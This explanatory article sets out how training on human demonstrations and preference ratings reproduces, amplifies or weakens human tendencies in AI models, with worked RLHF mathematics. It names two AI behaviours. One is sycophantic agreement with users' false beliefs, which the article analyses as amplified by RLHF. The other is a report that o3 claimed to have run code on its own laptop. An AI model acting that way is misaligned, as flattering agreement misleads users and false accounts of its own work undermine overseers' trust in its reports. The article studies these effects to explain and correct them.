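# How Training on Human Demonstrations and Preferences Passes Human Tendencies to AI Models

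## How models learn from people, and what can be passed on

Developers train AI models on text people wrote, records of what people did, and people's judgements of which outputs are better. This data contains knowledge and skill, but also habits, such as common mistakes, manners of speech, and a liking for being agreed with. Some of these habits appear in the trained model about as strongly as they do in people, while others become stronger or weaker, or disappear.

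One well-studied tendency is agreeing with the user. Chatbot developers pay people to compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public collection of such comparisons, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had asked the question themselves. They preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%; the rest were ties. This preference is mild, and finished chatbots lean much further. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on about 3,000 requests for personal advice. On average, 76% of the models' answers offered emotional validation, meaning reassurance and empathy without criticism, compared with 22% of human-written answers.

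These figures cannot be compared as before-and-after measurements, because one counts choices between two machine-written answers, the other counts how often a writer reassures, and the crowdworkers and the advice-givers were different people. To tell whether training strengthened a human tendency, we need to know who supplied which data and at what stage.

### The stages of training

A trained model is a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action or response in each situation. For a chess program, the situation is the board position and the actions are the legal moves. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the response is the text it writes next.

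The most direct way to get a policy from people is imitation learning. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define it as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, called the expert. Each demonstration records a situation and what the expert did in it, and training raises the probability that the policy assigns to that action. Designers do not generally expect the policy to outperform the expert, and the policy may also learn the expert's mistakes. A single record shows only the action taken, not how likely the expert was to choose each alternative, so the policy can learn how often people do something only from many records of similar situations.

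Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn by imitating huge amounts of text. In this stage, called pre-training, the model receives the opening of a document and learns to predict the next word or word fragment, so every document serves as a demonstration by its author. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that good prediction requires modeling the people in the text, for example by representing the goals, styles and tempers of the participants in a forum argument. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives the statistical reason. A speaker's traits, values and style persist across documents, so inferring who is speaking makes the words easier to predict. The resulting base model therefore imitates different kinds of authors rather than an average one. It continues a doctor's letter and a teenager's post differently, and a human tendency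 may appear in one and be absent from the other.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*). People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on these demonstrations much as it trained on text before. Marks and colleagues propose that post-training mainly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the base model can simulate. If so, an assistant can inherit traits from people who wrote nothing for its developer. *Story Imprinting* (2026) offers some support for this. After fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters, models showed the characters' traits when they answered as the assistant, although the stories gave no direct evidence of what the assistant was like. Marks and colleagues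 are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers.

People find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, and the next stage of training relies on this. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that a rater sees two or more answers to a prompt and marks which is better, often on a scale of how much better it is. Developers commonly reduce this rating to a win or a loss. The winning answer can still be wrong, because it only has to be better than the alternatives shown.

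Developers use these preference data to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Training fits the scores so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often raters would prefer one to the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards answers that score highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) adopts the standard formulation, in which a penalty keeps the chatbot near its starting point. A larger optimisation pressure, written β, moves it further from that point. Imitation training stops pushing a behaviour once the model shows it as often as people do, whereas in RLHF only the penalty limits how far the chatbot moves in pursuit of a higher score.

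Training on checkable tasks doesn't require a person to judge each answer. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run tests on a piece of code. People still pick the problems and write the checks, and the policy still starts from a model of human text, so human tendencies can survive this stage. Shapira and colleagues treat a bias in a learned reward as a statistical trace of the people who gave the feedback, whereas a bias in a correctness check indicates that someone specified the check badly. Developers also have AI models instead of people make some of the preference comparisons. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models.

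### Whose tendencies

The phrase "human data" covers several groups of people, who enter at different points.

| People | What they supply | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Writers of books, web pages, forum posts and code | Text to predict | Pre-training |
| Paid demonstrators | Model answers to prompts | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Paid raters | Comparisons between answers | Reward model |
| Users | Votes between two answers, thumbs up or down | Reward model, or evaluation only |
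| The general public | Nothing as a group | Outside yardstick for "human" behaviour |

Paid raters are not a random sample of the public. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models and follow detailed written instructions, so each comparison records a worker's judgement under someone else's guidelines. Users, by contrast, judge answers to their own questions, and a user whose question rests on a misconception may prefer the answer that confirms it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that reward models trained on ratings by the prompt's author are more sycophantic (they favour agreement with a user's view even when it is wrong) than those trained on ratings by someone else.

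The choice of raters may matter a lot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the crowdworkers favoured the more agreeable answer by 10.6 percentage points, users of a public model-comparison site by 8.6, and annotators in a five-country project by 1.5. The three collections also differed in their questions and instructions, so the raters alone may not explain the gap. Still, a model could match one group's preferences exactly and be far from those of another group or the general public.

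### Averages, spreads and baselines

A population-level tendency is a regularity in a group's behavior, either in its average or in its spread. It need not describe any one member. For example, a thousand people asked what they would tip in a restaurant might give answers that range from nothing to 30% and average 15%. A model whose answers vary as much over many runs but average 20% has shifted the average. If a model answers 15% every time, it matches the average but loses the spread, and a researcher who compared only averages would miss the difference.

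In a yes-or-no choice, the average and the variety change together. If 60 people in 100 say yes and the model says yes 95 times in 100, the average rises from 0.60 to 0.95, and the variance, which is p(1 − p) for a probability p of saying yes, falls from 0.24 to under 0.05.

Reproduction means that a model shows a tendency about as strongly as the people whose data it learned from. To establish it, a researcher needs measurements of those people on the same task. If the claim is about the whole population and not just its average, the researcher also needs to know how much those people vary.

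Amplification means that the model shows a tendency more strongly than the people it learned from. Whether a study finds amplification can depend on the baseline it uses. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) name two baselines, the training data and the humans who produced it, and report that studies typically find biases exaggerated in model outputs relative to them. These baselines can differ. People tend to post reviews when they are delighted or furious, so a model that copied reviews faithfully would match its training data but sound more extreme than the same people's everyday opinions. Preference data is harder to compare with model outputs because raters choose between answers rather than write their own. To show that RLHF amplified a tendency, a researcher has to measure the model before and after that stage and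 compare the change with how strongly the raters favored the tendency. The 76% and 22% figures above show a large gap between chatbots and people who write advice, but they don't show which training stage produced it. Cheng and colleagues also caution that Reddit, the source of their second dataset, records exchanges between strangers, who may advise one another differently than close friends do.

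Attenuation means that the model shows the tendency less strongly than the people, or not at all. Showing attenuation requires evidence that the people had the tendency, on a test hard enough to bring it out. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, found that the larger and instruction-tuned models relied less on the position of an answer in a list. This result only compares models with each other, so without people's answers to the same items, we can't tell whether any of the models relied on position less than people do.

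### Three explanations for a resemblance

When a model and people behave alike, the model may have learned the behaviour from human data. Both may instead have developed it because they faced the same problem under similar limits. Or the learning algorithm may have its own bias, similar to people's, which researchers call an inductive bias. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes inductive bias as the factors that lead a learner to favour some solutions over others when several fit the data.

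*Bias by Necessity* (2026) defends *task pressure* in general terms. It argues that people and language models share biases because both process information in sequence with limited access to what comes later, and that no shared mechanism is needed. Memory for lists provides a more concrete test, and researchers have used it to argue for all three explanations. People who study a list recall its beginning and end better than its middle, so a plot of accuracy against list position is U-shaped.

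In *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, Janik (2023) found the same curve in GPT-J, a base model with about six billion parameters. The prompt listed up to 20 facts of the form "Paul has a guitar", followed by some unrelated text and then a question about one of the people. Janik considered whether the architecture might resemble human memory, but favoured the explanation that people arrange their narratives to suit their own memories and the model had learned the resulting patterns from their text.

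Later work weakened that inference. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained models from random starting weights on lists of 64 randomly chosen nouns, which contained no human narrative. One task was to recall the whole list, and the other was to recall only the last few items, up to seven. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together developed the U-shape. A larger Llama model recalled almost everything, so its accuracy curve hardly dipped, but it still tended to start recalling from the two ends. An accuracy score alone would have missed this tendency, which is a reason to be careful with claims of attenuation. The demand to recall recent items explains the advantage at the end of the list. The advantage at the start seems to also need a particular kind of architecture, since it appeared in a different network that also generates its output in sequence but not in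 one that reads the list in both directions.

The architecture may do even more than that. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) measured how strongly each position in the input affects the network's final state. In networks with random weights, before any training, influence followed a U-shape, highest at the start and end of the input. Two design features account for this. Causal masking lets each position draw only on itself and earlier ones, which gives early words more routes to the output. Residual connections carry a position's signal straight past a layer, which preserves the last word's influence. The U-shape remained after ordinary pre-training. Chowdhury acknowledges that influence is not the same as accuracy of recall. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) attribute patterns of influence, which are often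 U-shaped, to the same two features together with the way the network encodes position.

Human text may still contribute to position bias. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found that causal masking favours early positions by itself, and that models can also learn strong position biases from their training data, so the two explanations can both be true. The list experiments do show that a model's resemblance to people is not enough to conclude that it learned the behaviour from them.

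A model can also pick up a tendency from its prompt. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and a Qwen model that people preferred 12 units of one imaginary currency to 11 units of another. The two currencies were equal in value, so this preference was no evidence that people liked the first currency itself, but the models still favoured it in later choices. When an experimenter's prompt describes what people do, a model may therefore give human-like answers that have little to do with any such bias in its training data.

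Some kinds of study can separate these possibilities better than others. Mathematical theory can show that a training rule must amplify a certain tendency under stated assumptions, but only measurement can show that real raters have that tendency. Studies of raters provide that measurement but do not examine the trained model. The cleanest test of learning from human data is to train copies of one model on datasets that differ only in the tendency, keeping the task and algorithm fixed, but cost usually limits such experiments to small models. Human games offer a close baseline because the players' moves are recorded, and a program that learned the same game without those moves can serve as a control. Comparisons of finished models with human subjects can establish how strong a resemblance is, but by themselves they cannot show where it came from. Marin-Llobet and colleagues therefore want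 companies to give outside researchers checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from successive training stages, so that they can measure what pre-training, fine-tuning and RLHF each contribute.

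## What copying many people teaches a model

When a policy trains on thousands of people's answers to the same question, it learns, with enough data, to give each answer about as often as those people did. This happens because imitation training usually penalizes the policy by −log π(a|s) for each record, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy assigned to the person's action a in situation s. If 70% of people answer yes, a policy that answers yes with probability q has an average penalty of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.7. A policy that always answered yes would have a far higher average penalty, because the penalty grows without limit as the probability of an action that someone took approaches zero.

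When many people supply the records, the best policy is therefore a weighted average of theirs:

π(a|s) = Σᵢ P(i|s) πᵢ(a|s)

Here πᵢ(a|s) is the probability that person i takes action a in situation s, and P(i|s) is person i's share of the records of that situation. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) derives the equal-weight version, assuming unlimited data and a policy flexible enough to fit any pattern. Real training only approximates this result, and the policy has to extrapolate to situations with no records.

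Training weights each person by the number of records they contributed. On a given topic, someone who wrote a thousand posts counts a thousand times as much as someone who wrote one, and people who never wrote about it don't count at all.

A model that copies many people also learns their mistakes, in proportion to how often they appear in the data. According to *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), most imitation algorithms assume that every demonstration came from an optimal policy. The paper's method instead gives each demonstrator an unknown skill level between 0 and 1, treats their records as a mix of good and bad behaviour, and tries to copy only the good part.

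The formula averages the probabilities of actions, not the actions themselves. Some robot policies are instead trained to minimize squared error, which makes the mean action the best prediction. If half the drivers in the data steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the mean action is to drive straight into it.

### How context selects a group

The weights P(i|s) depend on the situation, which for a language model includes everything written so far. For example, suppose experts answer a medical question wrongly 10% of the time and laypeople 50% of the time, on a forum where experts wrote a quarter of the answers. Given only the question, a policy that copies the forum would be wrong 40% of the time. Adding an opening in technical language that experts use nine times as often as laypeople raises the odds that an expert is writing from 1:3 to 3:1, by Bayes' rule, and lowers the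 error rate to 20%. An opening nine times as common among laypeople would instead raise the error rate to 49%. The policy has learned the same things in each case, but the prompt changes how often it copies each group.

To see whether a network would learn to do this, Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, trained a small one on an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles. Each article had a single author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third accepted both sets even where they conflicted. Although nothing in the data identified the authors, each article the network wrote fitted one kind of author, in proportions of 31%, 33% and 36%. A simple classifier could identify the author type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas started the network in the average state for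 the first type, it wrote as that type 89% of the time.

A name or a brief description can have a similar effect in a full-sized language model. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the bowling ball to land first. Developers have used the same effect to make a base model act as an assistant without further training. Marks and colleagues describe a prompt of fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant, which the base model continues in the same style.

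*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) measured how much an assigned persona changes a model's writing. The researchers gave personas to several models and collected 145,090 posts and comments. A classifier that used only patterns of words and letters picked the right persona out of 43 in 32.6% of cases, compared with 2.3% by chance. The personas clearly changed the text, but this test cannot show whether real people of those kinds would write similarly.

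Context may also affect how truthful a model is. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that truthful authors share features, so a model can infer from the prompt whether such an author is writing and continue the text accordingly. The paper does not establish whether these features indicate truth itself or only a style that often accompanies it, such as formal prose.

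### How sampling temperature changes the mixture

After training, developers can change how a model draws its answers from the learned probabilities. A setting called temperature, written τ, raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. Lowering τ below 1 makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer, and as τ approaches 0, the probability of the most common answer approaches 1.

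Whether lowering the sampling temperature τ helps depends on whether people make the same errors. Suppose 40% of people answer a question correctly and 15% make each of four different errors. Sampling at τ = 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The squares are 0.16 for the correct answer and 0.0225 for each error, so the correct answer's share rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.09), or 64%. If the other 60% all make the same error, the squares are 0.16 for the correct answer and 0.36 for the error, and the correct answer's share falls to 31%.

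| Temperature τ | Correct, if errors are scattered | Correct, if everyone makes the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 16% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues treat low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the people who contributed the training data, and use this to explain how a chess model can outplay all of them. The vote filters out errors that differ from person to person but amplifies errors that many people share. Suppose 60% of people answer a question wrongly. If their wrong answers are scattered, the correct answer can still be the most common one, and a model sampled at low temperature will usually give it. If they all make the same mistake, the model will usually repeat that mistake.

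Low temperature can therefore amplify a tendency that training only reproduced, so researchers need to know the temperature when they compare a model with people. Low temperature also reduces variety. The arithmetic is less simple in language models than in the example because temperature applies to one word fragment at a time. As a result, a model can give a less popular answer with one stock phrasing more often than a more popular answer that people phrase in many ways.

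### What the records leave out

The mixture formula describes what people recorded, which can differ from what they did. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme use the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" was about 15 times as common as "was on time". In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often per mile as planes, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. Gordon and Van Durme explain that people omit what their readers already know or can infer, and prefer to write about what interests others. A model that learned these frequencies would reproduce human writing accurately but give a poor picture of how often things happen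 in people's lives.

Larger models can correct for some of what people leave unsaid. "Green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books, presumably because nobody needs to be told that bananas are yellow. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked language models for the typical colours of 521 objects. Small models did about as well as counting phrases in the books, which gave the right colour for 36% of objects. The largest model, with 540 billion parameters, got 65% right after seeing five examples. As models grew beyond a certain size, their answers moved closer to human judgements but not to the phrase counts. However, the books were only a stand-in for the models' training data, and longer passages may state the colours outright.

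In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) examined the captions that vision-language models learn from. People tend to caption a photo "at the game today!" without counting the crowd or describing who stands where. The researchers estimated that only 0.1% of captions in one collection of about two billion described a spatial relation visible in the image. Across 32 versions of a model called OpenCLIP, more data and more parameters did not improve spatial or temporal reasoning and helped only slightly with negation.

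The two findings are compatible because only some omitted facts leave traces elsewhere. As Gordon and Van Durme point out, "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs. A caption that never mentions the size of a crowd contains no such trace, so people have to be asked for the size. When Kamath and colleagues had people caption 100 images using an older dataset's instructions, 2% of the captions contained a negation and 2% a reference to time. When the instructions asked for both, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. Evidently, people could describe these things but had left them out by habit.

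Records can also omit what the person saw or knew. A driver may brake because of a siren that the car's camera did not record. A policy trained on the recording alone can learn only how often drivers brake in scenes that look similar. It will brake about as often as people do, but whether it brakes will not depend on whether there is a siren.

Text has the same gap. Andreas notes that language models are trained on what authors wrote, without direct evidence of their mental states. People who write that they ran some code have usually run it. Marks and colleagues cite a report that o3, an OpenAI model, sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. They attribute such claims to the model drawing on human characters in its training data. Whatever the mechanism, o3 made a human claim without the experience that normally lies behind it.

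### Copying a correlate instead of the cause

Even when the records contain everything relevant, they may not show which part mattered. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The human knows that only the cup matters. A policy that finds the cup by looking for the bowl will succeed in every demonstration but fail once someone moves the bowl.

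Researchers call this causal confusion. The policy relies on something that accompanies the person's action instead of on what caused it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a driving policy whose input images show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on. When the policy drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it can fail to brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard is covered during training, the same network learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

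The problem is hard to notice because a policy that has it can match the human records better than one that doesn't. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment that compared two networks of the same design, one of which also received the car's recent path. That network predicted unseen human demonstrations more accurately, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. People usually keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a model that sees their recent actions can easily predict the next one by repeating the last. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. When the model drives, the last action is its own, so once it has stopped the car, it may keep repeating the stop and never start again.

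De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act on any subset of the available information, then experimented to find the subset the expert had used. They either asked the expert what to do in situations where policies using different subsets disagreed, or ran those policies and favoured the ones that earned more reward. Another approach is to record more about the demonstrator. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of people's gaze during demonstrations to steer the policy's attention towards the parts of the scene they looked at.

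These remedies have not solved the problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases in robotics, including policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Each case has so far needed its own fix or burdensome questioning of the expert during training. The paper also notes that some researchers dispute the diagnosis and blame the change in situations between training and use rather than confusion about causes. On either account, a policy's agreement with people on recorded situations is weak evidence that it will act like them elsewhere.

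### Small errors over long tasks

A policy's actions partly determine which situations it faces next. After a slight steering error, a car may be closer to the edge of the road than any demonstrator drove, so the data contain no example of how to get back. The policy's behaviour there depends on how it generalises. This complicates the argument that imitators are safe because they act as people do.

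Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much damage this can do. Suppose that a policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations its demonstrator visits, that the task has T steps, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

where J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π\*) is the demonstrator's. There are T opportunities for a first mistake, each with a probability of at most about ε, and one mistake can spoil up to T steps. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the extra cost could be as high as 10. If each mistake affected only its own step, it would be 0.1.

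This worst case does occur. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point to problems in which the extra loss grows with the square of T. They also introduce a remedy called DAgger, which runs the learned policy, gets the right action from the expert for each situation the policy reached, adds these answers to the data and retrains. The extra loss then grows only in proportion to T, if the expert could recover quickly from the policy's mistakes.

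Later work found that the harmful effect of task length depends on the kind of action. For discrete choices such as words or chess moves, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes recent theory in which measuring error with the logarithmic penalty, as language models already do, can remove this effect altogether. The result assumes that training can bring the policy's probabilities close to the expert's.

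This assumption fails for a deterministic policy whose actions vary continuously, like steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed tasks in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens even if the expert is also smooth and deterministic and the physical system dampens disturbances by itself. In these tasks, the demonstrations fit two different systems, and the corrections that steady one destabilise the other. More varied demonstrations can prevent the problem. In simulations, having the policy commit to several actions at a time also helped.

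An early slip can also change which authors a language model imitates. Andreas imagines a model that has begun a sentence about the best evidence about rutabagas and happens to choose the unlikely word "sentient" next. A plausible continuation is then one written by someone who believes that rutabagas are sentient, so the model mostly imitates people with that belief, even though they are rare in the data.

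## How preference ratings turn a small human tilt into a large one

A model that only copied its training data would agree with users about as often as the people in that data did, but RLHF can make it agree much more often.

### From votes to scores

Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters compare an answer that agrees with it to an answer that corrects it. They choose the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. To turn such votes into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

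P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. Solving for the difference gives the logarithm of the odds, where P is the share of votes that A wins:

r(A) − r(B) = log(P / (1 − P))

A 60% share therefore becomes a gap of log 1.5, or 0.405, between the scores. A 51% share becomes 0.04, and a 90% share becomes 2.2. Only the gaps have meaning, since adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predictions.

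In this example, the reward model's scores correctly predict that 60% of votes will go to the agreeing answer. The amplification happens when a developer trains the chatbot on these scores.

### From scores to behaviour

The goal of RLHF is to find the policy π with the highest value of

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the model at the start of this stage, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from it. The divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the answers π gives, and it equals zero when π and π₀ are identical. A larger β reduces the penalty for moving away from π₀.

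With only two possible answers, the calculation is short. Let b be the probability that the starting model agrees, q the probability that the trained model agrees, and d the reward gap. Leaving out a constant, the quantity to maximise is

qd − (1/β) [q log(q/b) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − b))]

The reward grows steadily with q, while the penalty grows faster and faster as q moves away from b. The best q is where the derivative is zero:

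log(q/(1 − q)) = log(b/(1 − b)) + βd

Training thus adds βd to the log-odds of agreeing. Since e^d equals the raters' own odds, this means that

odds after training = odds before training × (raters' odds)^β

The same rule holds for any number of answers. Writing x for the prompt and y for an answer, the optimal policy is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(βr(x,y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

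If the starting model agrees half the time, its odds of agreeing are 1. At β = 1 the trained model's odds are 1.5, so it agrees 60% of the time, just as the raters do. At β = 5 its odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so it agrees 88% of the time.

| Starting model agrees | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 20% | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

The raters vote 60 to 40 in every cell of this table. Their votes show which answer they prefer more often, but not how often a chatbot should give it. The reward for an agreeing answer is 0.405 higher than for a correcting one whether the model agrees half the time or nearly always, so only the penalty keeps the model from agreeing every time. Real training only approximates this optimum. Reward models also differ in scale, so the same β can shift the model further with one than with another.

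### When training increases agreement

Real answers differ in more than whether they agree. Some are clear and others ramble, and the reward model scores each answer as a whole. Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on such scores makes a behaviour more common. Let g be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for any other answer. Then, at the optimum,

change in agreement rate = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

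The covariance and Z, the average of e^(βr), are both calculated over the starting model's answers. Agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight e^(βr) than the others. In the example at β = 5, agreeing answers have a weight of 7.6 and correcting answers a weight of 1. The covariance is 1.65 and Z is 4.30, so agreement rises by 1.65/4.30 = 0.38, from 50% to 88%. The theorem covers any behaviour that researchers can score within fixed limits, so it also applies to flattery or hedging.

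For a behaviour that each answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting model's agreement rate, m₁ is the average weight of its agreeing answers and m₀ that of its correcting answers. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5 and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. A model that almost always corrects a false belief produces few agreeing answers for training to reinforce. According to Shapira and colleagues, such confidence effectively eliminates the amplification. The bottom row of the table suggests that this protection weakens under strong pressure: a model that starts at 1% reaches only 7% at β = 5, but 37% at β = 10.

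When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the condition simplifies. Training increases agreement if the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average reward than its correcting answers. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these two averages the mean reward gap.

Under stronger pressure, average scores can be a poor guide to how agreement will change, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 10% of corrections score 5 and the rest score 0. The agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.5, so a model that starts at 50% agreement moves to 51% at β = 0.1. At β = 1, the few excellent corrections get most of the weight, and agreement falls to 15%. Similarly, a few flattering answers with very high scores could raise agreement even if corrections scored better on average.

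The mean reward gap comes from votes between agreeing and correcting answers. If the votes fit the Bradley-Terry model, the gap equals the average log-odds of the agreeing answer winning. This average can be negative even when agreeing answers win most of the votes. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of the votes overall, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so mild training would reduce agreement.

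Real votes may not fit the model, which requires log-odds to add up. If A beats B and B beats C with log-odds of 1 each, A must beat C with log-odds of 2. For votes that break this rule, Shapira and colleagues prove the weaker result that the reward gap still favours agreement if the raters' tilt is large enough compared with the reward model's average error in predicting these votes.

Developers can also use a reward model without training the chatbot on it. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes N answers and the user receives the one with the highest score. The agreement rate then changes by

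N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. Since U depends only on rank, the size of the reward gap does not matter by itself. Suppose half of the chatbot's answers agree, and each of these scores slightly above every correction. The user would then receive a correction only if all N answers were corrections, so with five answers the agreement rate would be 97%. In practice the two groups' scores overlap, which weakens the effect.

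### A correction, and tests of the theory

Shapira and colleagues also derive a way to stop the increase. They consider all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model does, and find the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF result. A developer could obtain it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of each answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = (1/β) log(m₁/m₀), or 0 if this is negative

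In the running example λ is 0.405, which cancels the raters' tilt and keeps agreement at 50%. The correction does not remove any sycophancy the model had before RLHF. It also needs a program to detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer endorses the user's view only by what it emphasises, and training could exploit the program's mistakes. Setting λ separately for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty that holds the average agreement rate steady.

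They did not test this correction themselves, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

In their own experiments, they tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and either added a user's mistaken guess or had the user challenge the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They scored these answers with three public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. With each model, the answers meant to support the user had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts.

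On most prompts, the reward models favoured correction. Even the 30–40% figure may partly reflect tone, because the instruction to support the user also made the answers more encouraging, and the researchers did not control for sentiment or length.

They next used best-of-N selection on a different chatbot. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward gap favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. The theory made this result likely, because the same reward model had measured the gap and selected the answers. Still, the test shows that a gap measured on one model's answers can predict how sycophancy changes in another's. The chatbot was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before, although this comparison covers only one pair of models.

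### Why familiar answers crowd out others

Raters can also tilt towards a manner of writing. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this gives preference data a typicality bias, meaning that raters favour conventional text even when it is no better. They model the reward as

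r(x,y) = quality(x,y) + α log π₀(y|x)

The probability that a base model gives to an answer serves as the measure of how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives, before rescaling,

π₀(y|x)^γ × e^(β × quality(x,y)), with γ = 1 + αβ

The paper writes α/β instead of αβ because its β measures the strength of the penalty.

When several answers are equally good, as often happens with jokes or stories, their relative probabilities depend only on π₀^γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so common answers become more common. For example, if the starting model gives one joke 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and γ is 3, cubing the probabilities gives 0.216 and 0.064, which rescale to 77% and 23%. Sampling at a temperature of one third would have the same effect on these two probabilities, but training builds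 the change into the model.

To measure α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers in which raters had marked both answers as equally correct, and tested whether the more typical answer received the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. When two answers differed in typicality by one standard deviation, the fitted model gave the more typical one about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful, close to the 60% in the running example.

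These values of α do not directly give γ for a real chatbot, because the researchers averaged the log-probability over the word fragments in each answer, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. If typical answers are often clearer, raters may have had a good reason to prefer them.

Zhang and colleagues also used five base models to check four preference datasets. The preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. They did not control for correctness in this test, and in one dataset GPT-4, not people, judged the answers.

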